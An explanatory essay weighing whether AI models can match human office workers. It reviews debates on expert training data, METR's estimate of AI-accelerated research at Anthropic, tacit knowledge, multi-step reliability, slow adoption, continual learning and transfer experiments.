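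Patel has since become much more open to the idea. In August 2026 he said that Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that automated research could greatly speed up progress. By November, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he was forecasting superintelligence by 2030. He still held, as he had in 2025, that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, but he no longer inferred from this that highly capable AI must be a long way off.

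### Which kind of parity is at stake

The argument hardly counts against task parity. Patel grants that developers can train models on the common tasks of an analyst or accountant, and that this pays despite the inefficiency because the cost is spread over billions of sessions.

This view bears most directly on learner parity. A model that needs hundreds of experts and hundreds of attempts per task to acquire a lasting skill doesn't match a new employee, who might get one explanation and two tries. Fast learning within a session could narrow the difference, if the session is long enough and the model can carry forward what it learned. In reply to an earlier version of Patel's argument, the AI research newsletter Interconnects argued that continued scaling would produce something indistinguishable from human learning. If so, inefficient training would matter no more to an employer than how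 many years a new recruit had spent at school.

Whether needing so many examples keeps models from matching human workers depends on the job. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel argues that models can't do whole jobs as well as people if they can carry only written notes from one session to the next. But he accepts that some jobs are predictable enough for training to cover in advance. Others, including software engineering, involve daily problems unlike anything in the training data, and he would bet that overall demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. As he says, how much of a job developers can't prepare models for is more a question about jobs than about AI research.

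## The view that expert data is not what drives progress

In August 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Patel he thought that buying more expert data had mattered much less to AI progress than better methods, more computing power and the growing amount of work that AI does itself. Patel had said that since GPT-3, an industry worth tens of billions of dollars had "systematically collected and codified expert human judgment", and he thought models owed much of their programming skill to it. The founders of Mechanize also treat expert data as a main reason why models improve, though they disagree with Patel about where it will lead.

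His claim is about the recent growth in the expert data developers buy, not about whether they needed experts at all. He thinks it wouldn't have made a huge difference if developers had skipped the last two doublings of expert data, leaving them with a quarter as much. He later wrote that AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each company had held its spending on human-made examples and labels at about $100 million a year, a figure based on his judgement rather than on measurement.

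How much progress comes from expert data also depends on what counts as data. Models now train on much better web text than in 2019, mostly because researchers have learned how to filter it. Greenblatt counts this improvement as research, because nobody paid experts to write the text. By the same definition, working out how to design a good simulated office is research, and only the hours people spend writing and marking its tasks are expert data.

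### What developers spend

Greenblatt guessed that developers spend 10 or 20 times as much on computing as on data. Patel agreed that computing takes the overwhelming share of spending, but said this was partly because it is easier to buy more computing than more data.

Public figures give only a loose estimate of the ratio of computing spending to data spending. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the data industry, cites insiders' rough estimate of more than $10 billion a year in data spending, nearly all of it from about five companies, which would average about $2 billion each. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the ratio would be about 20 to 1 if Anthropic spent $2 billion a year on data. But Anthropic's computing bill is growing fourfold each year, and Epoch AI put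 it at only $6.8 billion for 2025, which would make the ratio about 3 to 1. Some of the computing also serves customers and contributes nothing to new models.

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, reach the opposite conclusion. They estimate that data-labelling companies' revenue in 2024 was about 3.1 times the computing cost of training that year's leading models. In one small project, a model learned to write database queries with $360 of computing and 600 annotated examples, which they think cost about $60,000 to produce. However, they count only each model's final training run and leave out the experiments before it. Greenblatt's argument is largely about those experiments, because researchers use them to find better methods.

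Patel also cited the price of Mechanize, which he put at close to $2 billion. Greenblatt replied that if spending shows what drives progress, computing must matter far more. Patel then compared data to oil, which makes up about 1.5% of GDP although the economy would stop without it. Greenblatt accepted the comparison but said it contradicted Patel's argument, which had used a high price as evidence of importance.

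### Average and marginal value

Patel's and Greenblatt's claims are compatible because they concern different measures of value. The average value of expert data is its total contribution to progress divided by the amount developers buy, while its marginal value is what a little more would add. Oil, for example, has a very high average value, but one more barrel is worth only about its market price. Patel's comparison shows that expert data could be indispensable, while Greenblatt asks what would happen if developers bought less of it.

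A formula that economists often use, the Cobb-Douglas function, allows both to be right. Suppose that

progress = *K* × *D*ˢ × *R*¹⁻ˢ

where *D* is expert data, *R* is computing and *K* is a constant. A developer that divides its budget as well as possible will spend a share *s* of it on data. Cutting data to 1/*k* of its former level then divides progress by *k*ˢ. The table applies this to Greenblatt's two ratios, ignoring salaries and other costs.

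| Expert data falls to | Computing to data 20 to 1 (*s* = 1/21) | Computing to data 10 to 1 (*s* = 1/11) |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 6% slower | 12% slower |
| A tenth (such as $1 billion to $100 million) | 10% slower | 19% slower |
| A twentieth (such as $2 billion to $100 million) | 13% slower | 24% slower |
| Nothing | progress stops | progress stops |

Greenblatt's figure of less than 25% is therefore about what one would expect if his spending ratios are right. But the formula assumes that developers can buy as much data as they want at the going price. If Patel is right that they can't, perhaps because few people can design good tasks, extra data is worth more than its share of the budget suggests.

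"Progress" is also an average over everything a model does. If developers stopped paying lawyers for training data, overall progress might hardly slow while progress in law slowed a great deal. Greenblatt's claim could therefore be true of AI in general but not of building a model that can do a lawyer's job.

### Who builds the environments

Greenblatt argues that RL environments are much better than in 2024 mainly because developers know which ones to build and how to structure them, and because AI does a lot of the building. He suspects developers already use one kind that starts with working code for training a neural network. The builder adds a subtle bug, and a rubric checks whether the model has found it. Because the builder already knows the answer, developers don't need to hire an expert for each new task.

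A developer could do much the same with credit memos. A model could invent a thousand borrowers, each with a one-off gain hidden in the accounts, and the developer would need the analyst's insight only once. This works for problems that somebody has already identified, but it wouldn't reveal an unwritten standard that the analysts follow.

Google's deal with Mechanize fits this argument fairly well, since Google seems to have paid mainly for people who know how to design tasks. By Greenblatt's definition, most of that $1.5 billion or more would count as research spending.

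Greenblatt proposed a thought experiment to separate the effect of better training methods from that of expert data. After pretraining, one team trains a model with the best methods of 2026 but hardly any experts, while another uses the methods of 2024 and a huge number of experts. Greenblatt expects the first team's model to do quite well. He acknowledged that a leading model would build much of that team's training material, and that it isn't clear it could produce a model better than itself. The leading model would also have learned some of its judgement from earlier expert data. The experiment could therefore show that developers need few additional experts, but not that they could have reached the capabilities of 2026 without the ones they had already hired.

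Greenblatt also thinks most labelling requires generally decent judgement rather than more expertise than the model has. The medical experiment by Gunjal and colleagues gives him some support, because rubrics that a model wrote without seeing a reference answer worked nearly as well in training as physicians' rubrics. But if ordinary judgement were enough, it is hard to see why developers would pay lawyers up to $400 an hour. The cost may be small next to their computing bills, but they presumably think the lawyers add something.

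Greenblatt's last piece of evidence is that Anthropic doesn't seem to hire many mathematicians or security specialists to label data, yet its models keep getting better at mathematics and at finding security flaws. This is an outsider's impression. Computers can also check many results in both fields, so one would expect experts to matter least there. But Greenblatt says models have also improved a great deal at work that is hard to check, such as writing essays, and he attributes part of this to skills carrying over from other training.

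### Training a model to adapt

Greenblatt suspects that a typical training environment for Mythos, Anthropic's most capable line of models, looks very different from the work people give it. He thinks Mythos can do that work mostly because skills transfer from its training environments, with help from a small amount of realistic data.

He therefore expects that practice in many environments that reward quick learning will prepare a model for a workplace it has never seen, such as TSMC. In each environment the model would have limited resources, and a mistake could leave it much worse off. Facts about one environment would be little use in the next, so the training should mostly strengthen general habits, such as finding out how things work before committing resources. At TSMC, the model would learn the company's methods through a more powerful version of the way models already learn from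 a long prompt.

Greenblatt points to models' improvement at learning large codebases. He thinks Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 could reach only about the understanding a person gains in a day, while the best models of August 2026 reach about what a person gains in a few weeks. The newer models do this partly by using many sub-agents that each read some of the code and report back. Developers can train this skill directly, because tests can show whether a complicated change to the code works.

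Dario Amodei of Anthropic described a similar aim in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that Anthropic doesn't build environments to cover every possible skill, just as it doesn't pretrain a model on every possible sentence. He compared this to OpenAI's early language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of mostly literary text, and getting better at that text didn't help it much with other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. For example, it could roughly continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices it had never seen. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same change as it moves from mathematics competitions to programming and then to many other tasks.

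A weakness of the comparison is that the web already contained an enormous variety of text for OpenAI to collect, whereas someone has to build each environment. A thousand environments may be less varied than they seem if they all end with a spreadsheet and a rubric. Using AI to build environments makes variety easier to produce, but the AI may also repeat the same few ideas.

Amodei also thinks data matters. In the interview he listed seven things that determine how good a model becomes, two of which were the quantity of data and its quality and breadth. His position is close to that of Mechanize's founders, who also want varied environments so that models will learn to adapt. He agrees with Greenblatt that developers don't need to cover every job, and he doubts it will matter that models need so much training data, because they learn well within a session. He was less certain about work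 that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, though he said Anthropic already saw substantial generalisation to such work.

Patel doubted that general ability could replace experience, arguing that a very smart Ivy League graduate put in charge of negotiating a deal with Iran just wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt answered that someone good at picking up new fields would do pretty well after some time to practise and talk to people, because most fields are fairly shallow. On his account, the model would still need expert colleagues to answer its questions, but wouldn't need them to write its training tasks.

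### Automating AI research first

Developers could also avoid collecting data on every profession by automating AI research and using the automated researchers to find a better way for models to learn. Greenblatt thinks AI research is unusually well suited to training models on. A developer can ask a model to train a small network on eight chips, and reward the model for reaching a given accuracy sooner. The developer could also ask it to build an image classifier, or a game-playing model that keeps improving as it plays, which is a small version of learning on the job.

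These tasks give more useful feedback than many problems in mathematics, where researchers often can't tell whether a proof is nearly finished. If the goal is to train a network twice as fast, a researcher can see when the work is halfway there. Improvements also tend to add up without interfering. The model could then try its ideas in small additional training runs on larger models and in a few experiments at full scale. Developers could turn successful experiments into new environments, so the research would produce some of its own training data.

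Greenblatt thought the hardest part to automate would be decisions about very large training runs, because a developer gets only a few attempts. In August 2026 he expected full automation of AI research in about 2030 or 2031, and AI that could outperform people at every job, including at learning the job from scratch, in about 2033.

Patel asked how an automated researcher would know whether its new model was good at Texas politics or running a business, since nobody can put those in a test environment. Greenblatt suggested keeping some environments out of training to measure transfer, and trying the model on real tasks that last a few days. He added that AI could transform the world even if it stayed poor at politics, as long as it could design chips, factories and robots well enough. That may be true, but such an AI still couldn't do a politician's job.

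### Why teach a researcher to make slides?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel took developers' purchases of slide-making tasks as a sign that they don't rely on AI improving itself. Later evidence suggests that Anthropic, at least, does. Its *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a future in which Claude continuously improves itself as "closing the loop". In October 2026, Anthropic published the filing for its public share sale. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads closing the loop as the company's core business plan, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed.

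Customers who pay for AI-made slides also help fund the research. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue grew from about $1 billion in 2024 to $9–10 billion in 2025. Patel's argument does bear on timing, because Anthropic would have had much less reason to pay for its models to practice in Excel if it had been sure in 2025 that automated researchers would solve learning within months.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

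METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has produced the best public evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing and AI use. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which they published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

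METR based the public estimate on an index that combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the main result at 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

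Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Cotra (2026) works through a rough estimate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

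1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, it has to increase by the square of that speed-up, or about four to nine times.
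3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase needed by late 2026 is perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. AI's work therefore seems to have become important even sooner than he predicted.

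This supports his view of what made progress *faster*. If AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, growth in expert data can account for no more than the remaining 20%. But this doesn't show what produced the progress Anthropic was already making, and expert data may have contributed a good deal to that. Cotra's estimate doesn't show it either, because it includes labour and computing but not expert data.

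The assessment also does not show that automated research will solve learning efficiency. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes it as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but thinks a shortage of computing for experiments could still slow progress later. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, and METR says the connection to broader real-world abilities is uncertain.

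## The view that a job is more than tasks one can train for

In well-specified tasks like those behind METR's estimate, someone has already decided what needs to be done and what counts as success. People who hold the fourth view think much of a job lies outside such tasks. They argue that professionals rely on knowledge they can't put into words, and so can't put into a rubric. Much of what professionals know also applies to only one workplace, where training a model would never be worth the money. And the steps of a job depend on one another, so a model that is good at each step can still fail at the whole job.

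### Knowing more than one can tell

In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise an adult's face in a baby photograph without being able to say how. The labour economist David Autor used this point to explain which work computers had taken over. A conventional program follows rules a programmer has written down. Bookkeeping has such rules, but nobody could write down the rules for choosing a cancer patient's treatment or making a persuasive argument. Computers therefore replaced many clerks and made doctors, lawyers and managers more valuable.

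In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024), Autor argues that AI's strengths are the opposite of those of rule-based software. He considers AI untrustworthy with facts and numbers but "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge", because it learns from examples instead of rules. So Polanyi's point is a much weaker objection to a model that imitates an analyst's memos than it was to the expert systems of the 1980s, against which it was strong.

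A rubric is more like a set of rules, since an expert has to state the criteria. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much stated criteria leave out. They collected 2.8 million texts and people's verdicts on them, such as whether a software project accepted a contribution or how many votes a story got. For each of 42 kinds of verdict, they built one predictor from written criteria and program checks, and trained another directly on the texts and verdicts. In code, mathematics, journalism and law, the criteria and checks captured at least 85% of what the directly trained model could predict, though they missed more than a quarter on some individual tasks in code and mathematics. In humour, fiction and peer review, they captured 61–85%.

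The measure behind these percentages is the chance that a predictor ranks a preferred text above one that people passed over, so guessing scores 0.5. On votes for stories in one Reddit forum, the written criteria scored 0.665 and the directly trained model 0.792. The criteria therefore captured

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) ≈ 57%

of the predictable part. Some of the trained model's lead came from cues unrelated to quality. Removing them lowered its score towards 0.73, which is still well ahead.

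The gap between what was predictable and what written criteria captured was largest where crowds vote and smallest where experts pick a few winners. That is encouraging for professional work, because a credit memo has to satisfy only a few experienced readers. Peer review is less encouraging. Its judges are also experts, yet written criteria captured only 64% of what was predictable about paper prizes. Spangher and colleagues suggest that small research communities set their own standards, which newcomers learn by taking part. A bank's credit committee might well be similar. The researchers claim to have ruled out several other explanations for the gap, but not to have proved that it is tacit knowledge.

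They also found that the more weight a model of people's preferences gives to written criteria, the less it captures of the preferences those criteria miss. This would help explain why rubric training made medical answers more complete but less useful. However, the model they trained directly on people's verdicts learned much of what the criteria missed, so a developer with enough verdicts can train on them as well as on the criteria.

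Demonstrations can convey knowledge that the demonstrator never states. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this in mathematics tutoring for young children. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step method for responding to a pupil's mistake. Cho and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o 320 conversations, each with a novice's reply and an expert's, and asked it to describe how the experts think. They recruited about 100 novice tutors for each kind of guidance. With no guidance, the novices' replies scored 0.84 points out of ten below the experts'. The three-step method cut the gap to 0.43 points, and GPT-4o's guidance closed it.

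GPT-4o also did the scoring, although experienced tutors checked a sample. Replies based on its guidance beat those based on the experts' method mainly on how caring they sounded, and did not differ significantly in usefulness. Two steps in its guidance are to acknowledge effort and to end with encouragement, which the experts' method includes only as options in a long list. The experts had evidently practised this small piece of tacit knowledge without giving it much prominence when they explained their method.

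Reviewers' comments in the margins of drafts are another source. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) has a model infer a rubric from such comments, use it to predict what the reviewers will say, and revise it where the predictions are wrong. A bank could do this with twenty years of marked-up memos. But all these methods need some record of the behaviour, and an analyst who recommends a smaller loan because the borrower's finance director sounded evasive on the phone may leave no record of the reason.

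### One laboratory's slides

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a dinner with an AI researcher and a biologist. The biologist's recent work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that". Patel agreed that they could, but thought it wouldn't be worth building a training run for the way this laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task.

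Suppose the biologist judges 5,000 dots a year at ten seconds each. That is about 14 hours' work, worth $700 at $50 an hour. If a custom training run costs $5,000 in labelling and engineers' time, it would take seven years to pay for itself, and by then the laboratory will probably have changed its stain. A new colleague could learn the task in an afternoon. For credit memos, by contrast, a developer can spread the cost of training over a million uses.

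One reply is that AI could run the training itself. Greenblatt made this point in 2025 about a similar complaint from Patel, that models never learned his preferences for editing podcast material. In a comment reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Greenblatt suggested that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve the problem, and that developers just hadn't offered it as an easy feature. If the training cost the laboratory $200 instead of $5,000, it would pay for itself within four months.

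Patel says that workers do a hundred things a day that require judgement and local knowledge, and that these change from one day to the next. If a task comes up only twice, even a $200 training run is a waste. The model would have to learn the task on the spot from a brief explanation, as a new colleague does.

### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose a job has 20 steps and all of them must succeed. If each step independently succeeds 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. A model can therefore do very well on short tasks and still fail at most long ones.

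This arithmetic assumes that the steps fail independently. Without that assumption, a 95% success rate per step is compatible with almost any success rate for whole jobs. 95% of jobs succeed if the failures are all in the one job in twenty that the model can't do at all, and none succeed if every job contains exactly one failure. Real work has some of both patterns. A model that misunderstands the request will fail at many steps together, while a wrong figure on the first page can spoil later steps that the model would otherwise have done well.

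In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to a machine-learning conference, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan draws a related distinction between two kinds of agent with 70% accuracy. One succeeds every time on the same 70% of tasks, and the other has a 30% chance of failing at any task. A firm can use the first agent for the tasks that agent does well. Narayanan calls the second "pretty useless" and says none of the agent tests his team examined distinguished between the two.

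The unpredictable agent's one advantage is that a second attempt may work. The table shows how often the 20-step job succeeds if a check catches some of the failed steps and the model retries each of those once.

| Failed steps that the check catches | 95% success per step | 99% success per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 82% |
| Half | 59% | 90% |
| Four in five | 79% | 96% |
| All | 95% | 99.8% |

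These results assume that the check never rejects good work and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. The second assumption is often wrong. A model that misreads the bank's lending policy will probably misread it again, in which case retrying adds nothing. In the first column of results, the quality of the check matters about as much as the quality of the work. In 2025 Greenblatt considered models worse than people at reliably judging their own work. A program or a separate model may judge it better when the step has a clear right answer.

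Mowshowitz argues that most office work does divide into steps someone can check. A firm can have one model prepare a tax return, a second check each part, and both refer anything odd to the client. He adds that the human standard is low, giving the example of accountants at a prestigious firm who once forgot to include his city tax.

People may still have to check everything the model does. Tawil (2026) notes in *The AI Labor Debate*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that a model that is right 99% of the time often saves less than expected because nobody knows in advance which 1% is wrong. The saving depends on how long a check takes. If a memo takes four hours to write and one to check, a bank that checks every memo still saves three hours on each. If checking means rebuilding the calculations from the original accounts, most of the saving is gone.

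### Why capable models might not replace workers

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that even much better models wouldn't quickly replace workers. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to earlier general technologies such as electricity. Factory owners didn't benefit when they first replaced steam engines with electric power and changed nothing else. The benefits came after about 40 years, once they had reorganised factories around the assembly line and changed how they trained and hired people.

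In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan divides the spread of AI into four stages: models improve, companies build products on them, some people adopt the products early, and finally whole organisations adapt. He thinks the last stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software. The barriers include unreliable models, old computer systems, regulation and the tacit knowledge of professions such as law and medicine. He says the next model release will not remove any of them.

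He also divides each job into deciding what to do, executing it and delivering the result. In software, execution means writing and debugging code, which he puts at perhaps a third of the work. Even if that third took no time, the same engineers could produce only 1.5 times as much. The rest includes finding out what customers need and understanding the code well enough to answer for it. Narayanan thinks this part grows as execution gets faster, and the "meta-work" that Anthropic's employees took on fits his account. But his division describes the work that current products speed up, and it doesn't show that developers couldn't also train models to interview customers or maintain systems.

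Measurements of reliability by Narayanan's team are stronger evidence. The team assessed whether agents behave consistently, cope with small changes in their surroundings, can tell when they have failed, and fail in ways that people can undo. Across about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan concludes that an agent cannot yet be general-purpose, work on high-stakes tasks, and work without a person in control all at once, though any two of these are possible together.

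Patel rejects slow adoption as an explanation for why firms weren't getting more out of AI in 2025. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants manage to join an economy immediately, and says a true AGI could do the same. Patel thinks an AGI would be easier to take on than a person. It could read a firm's messages and files in minutes, and an employer that had tested one copy would know what it was getting from the next, whereas hiring a stranger always carries risk. He infers that if firms aren't using models this way, the models must lack something that people have.

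This reply is about an AI worker that doesn't exist yet, so it is compatible with most of what Narayanan says about today's agents. But it weakens the comparison with electricity, because a model as capable as a good manager could help reorganise the firm using it, which an electric motor couldn't do for a factory.

The comparison with immigrants also has limits. A foreign doctor, however skilled, usually needs a local licence before treating patients. Tawil lists licensing rules in medicine, law and finance among the reasons for slow adoption, along with uncertainty about who is liable when AI makes a serious mistake. A model could know everything a lawyer knows and still not be allowed to sign a court filing, a barrier that legislators could remove but more training can't.

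Firms may also not need a humanlike worker. Mowshowitz expects that even if models stopped improving, businesses would gradually reorganize their work around what models can do. An accounting firm could have people talk to clients and models do the rest. It would then need far fewer accountants, even if no model ever matched an accountant at the whole job.

### How far models can learn at work

Whether a model can fit in like Byrnes's immigrant depends on how well it learns after deployment. It can learn by reading a great deal within one session, keeping notes for later sessions, or having its weights updated.

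Models have improved most visibly at reading within a session. Greenblatt told Patel that an hour a model spends with a large body of code is worth a few weeks of a person's time with it, but not two years. This is one experienced user's estimate, not a measurement. Code is also an easy case because most of what there is to know is in the files, whereas the biologist's laboratory may have written down very little about its slides.

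In 2025, Patel doubted that notes could do much more. He compared them to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending the student away at the first mistake, and giving written instructions to the next student, who has never played. Mowshowitz replied that the instructions can be extremely long and include many worked examples, and that the teacher can send in the same student in the same state as often as needed. A model can also write programs that do the difficult part.

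The tutoring experiment is in effect a test of such notes, because GPT-4o wrote its guidance in one session and used it in others. Its replies scored 0.28 points out of ten higher when it drew its notes from the 320 conversations than when it wrote them from general knowledge. Newer models may gain more, since GPT-4o was old by 2026 and Cho and colleagues could fit no more conversations into its prompt. But the notes worked less well when GPT-4o had to fit them into three steps, which suggests that how a model organises its notes matters as well as what it has read.

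Notes can also leave out crucial details. Patel found that a coding agent would undo an improvement they had worked out together because the agent's summary of the session left out the reason for the change. Mowshowitz suggested putting the reason in a code comment beside the line it explains. Human programmers do this for colleagues who weren't there, so an office that already documents its decisions well should be easier for a model to learn.

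Changing a model's weights would come closest to how people learn. Greenblatt thought in 2025 that people notice when something went well or badly and adjust, and that reinforcement learning could work similarly. Models were worse at judging outcomes and learned less from each one, but he considered both to be differences of degree. Narayanan is more doubtful. He says that researchers working on continual learning have mostly tried to stop new training from erasing old skills, and have paid less attention to making a model better at a problem the longer it works on it.

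According to Tawil, in April 2026 models still didn't update themselves from users' feedback. In August Patel described a slower version of this process, carried out by people, in which a developer sees a kind of work it wants its model to do and trains the model for it. He expected this to become much more automatic. Millidge had suggested to him that specialised agents might be deployed to do work and periodically send back what they had learned, which the developer would then combine into one model.

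Forecasters disagree about when models will learn a job's details and preferences as well as a person does. In 2025 Patel put even odds on this happening by 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, put even odds on it happening by the end of 2028, because he expected automated research to speed up the work. In the scenario, developers retrain their models on recent experience every week, and eventually every day.

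Patel expects the gains from pooling experience to diminish. The first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a lot that was new to the others, the next thousand less, and the millionth perhaps almost nothing. Pooling would be enough to teach the skills that most consultants share. It helps much less with local knowledge, because what one copy learns about a laboratory's slides is of little use in a laboratory that prepares them differently.

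## Whether training on some kinds of work improves others

In the May 2025 interview, Patel asked Douglas whether developers would have to build a custom environment for every skill, which he feared could take a decade, or whether models could learn new skills in a more general way. The answer changes the likely cost of automating office work by a factor of thousands. In the earlier illustration, a developer bought 1,000 examples of each of 18,797 tasks for about $19 billion. If practice at one task prepared a model for the rest of the same occupation, 1,000 examples for each of 923 occupations would be enough, at a cost of about $0.9 billion. If skills also carried over between occupations, a few thousand examples might be enough for all office work and would cost a few million dollars.

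When training on some tasks improves a model's performance on tasks it didn't train on, researchers call it transfer. Transfer presumably gets harder as the new work becomes less like the old. A model trained on credit memos might next have to write one about a new borrower, use unfamiliar loan software at another bank, or write a legal brief, each less like its training than the last. Greenblatt thinks Anthropic's Mythos models rely on transfer for most of their work, but this is one outsider's impression. The controlled experiments mostly use smaller models whose weights anyone can download.

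### New tasks and new tools

Training on very few examples can improve a model's performance on new tasks of the same kind. *BankerToolBench* (2026) tests models on tasks drawn from the work of junior investment bankers and marks each task against more than 100 criteria. It reports training two small models on 80 of the tasks and testing them on 20 others. The model with 4 billion weights improved from 1% to 13%, and the one with 32 billion improved from 3% to 12%, or to 14% with a different training method. Both models still failed at most of the work, and 20 tasks are too few for precise figures. Like Mercor's larger gain in corporate law, these gains are within a single profession.

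Using new tools is a harder test of whether training carries over. CoreCraft, Surge AI's simulated PC parts retailer, gives a model 23 software tools for tasks such as looking up orders and checking whether parts fit together. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6 on 1,000 CoreCraft tasks, then tried it on four tests built by other people.

| Outside test | Before | After |
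|---|---|---|
| Calling one software function (BFCL Simple) | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| Calling several functions at once (BFCL Parallel) | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Customer service for a shop (τ²-Bench Retail) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Long tasks in 32 applications (Toolathlon) | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The Toolathlon result is better evidence of transfer, because the shop is close to what the model had practised. Toolathlon's 108 tasks use 604 tools and include grading coursework and managing servers. After training, the model solved about seven more tasks per run and took an average of 33 turns per task, up from 28. The extra turns suggest that it had learned to keep looking and to check its results, which is useful with any software.

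But this was one training run on one model, with nothing to compare it to. Mehta and colleagues credit the realism and variety of CoreCraft, which is the kind of product Surge AI sells. Testing this would require training a second copy of GLM 4.6 on the same number of cheap, artificial tasks, and they acknowledge that they haven't run such comparisons. The trained model also remained weak in server monitoring and in the note-taking program Notion, where it failed every task at least once in three runs.

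Results from cheaper environments suggest that realism may not be essential. In *AgentMercury* (2026), a model with 4 billion weights practised in AI-generated business settings. It improved most clearly on other tests of tool use, but also in mathematics, programming and scientific computing. *ReTerm* (2026) reports that a model trained on command-line work beat its starting version on all four tests from other fields, including spreadsheets. The model also did well with different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools.

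*Rufus-Air* (2026) found much less transfer. Its developers trained a model on about 2,000 tool-use tasks in artificial environments. The model's scores rose on new tasks of the same kind, but held steady or rose only modestly on tests of mathematics, science, programming and following instructions.

### New professions

The most discouraging results come from *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which tested 18 models that other people had trained with reinforcement learning, comparing each with the model it started from. Scores rose by an average of 2.9 points in fields that the training had covered, but fell by 3.2 points in other fields. Models trained on mathematics, programming or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in programming, but lost 0.3 on tests of law, finance, medicine and fact-checking.

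These models had all trained in different ways, so Hu and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights on 40,000 problems each, one on mathematics, one on programming and one on a mixture of other subjects. None improved significantly overall in the fields it had not trained on. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 overall in the other fields, although it improved at programming. The gap between trained and untrained fields widened as training went on.

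Hu and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the reasoning is structured. Solutions in mathematics and programming proceed by definite logical steps, while a legal or financial question may depend on interpreting a long document or weighing conflicting evidence. If they are right, the rapid progress in fields where answers can be checked does little to improve models' accounting work.

The averages are less reliable than they look, though. One model trained on programming lost 23 points outside its field, while a version with twice as many weights gained 24. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in the fields they were trained on. Some scores are also too low to measure knowledge. A model trained on finance fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on medical questions whose only answers are yes, no and maybe. Guessing would score about a third, so the model had probably failed to give its answers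 in the required form. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with a model from another family, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere.

A later experiment with a much larger model and more varied training was more encouraging. In *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.7 on 1,465 questions about long professional documents. The questions came from experts in ten fields, including insurance, construction and healthcare. After two rounds of training, the share of answers that met every criterion rose from 11.0% to 24.5% on 100 new questions of the same kind.

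The researchers then tested the model on the 220 public tasks of OpenAI's GDPval, which require using tools and producing files. The model had not practised either in this training. Its average share of the rubric points rose from 57% to 75% after a third round. In the four GDPval sectors that had no counterpart in the training, the share of tasks on which the model earned at least 90% of the points rose from 20.0% to 33.7% after the second round.

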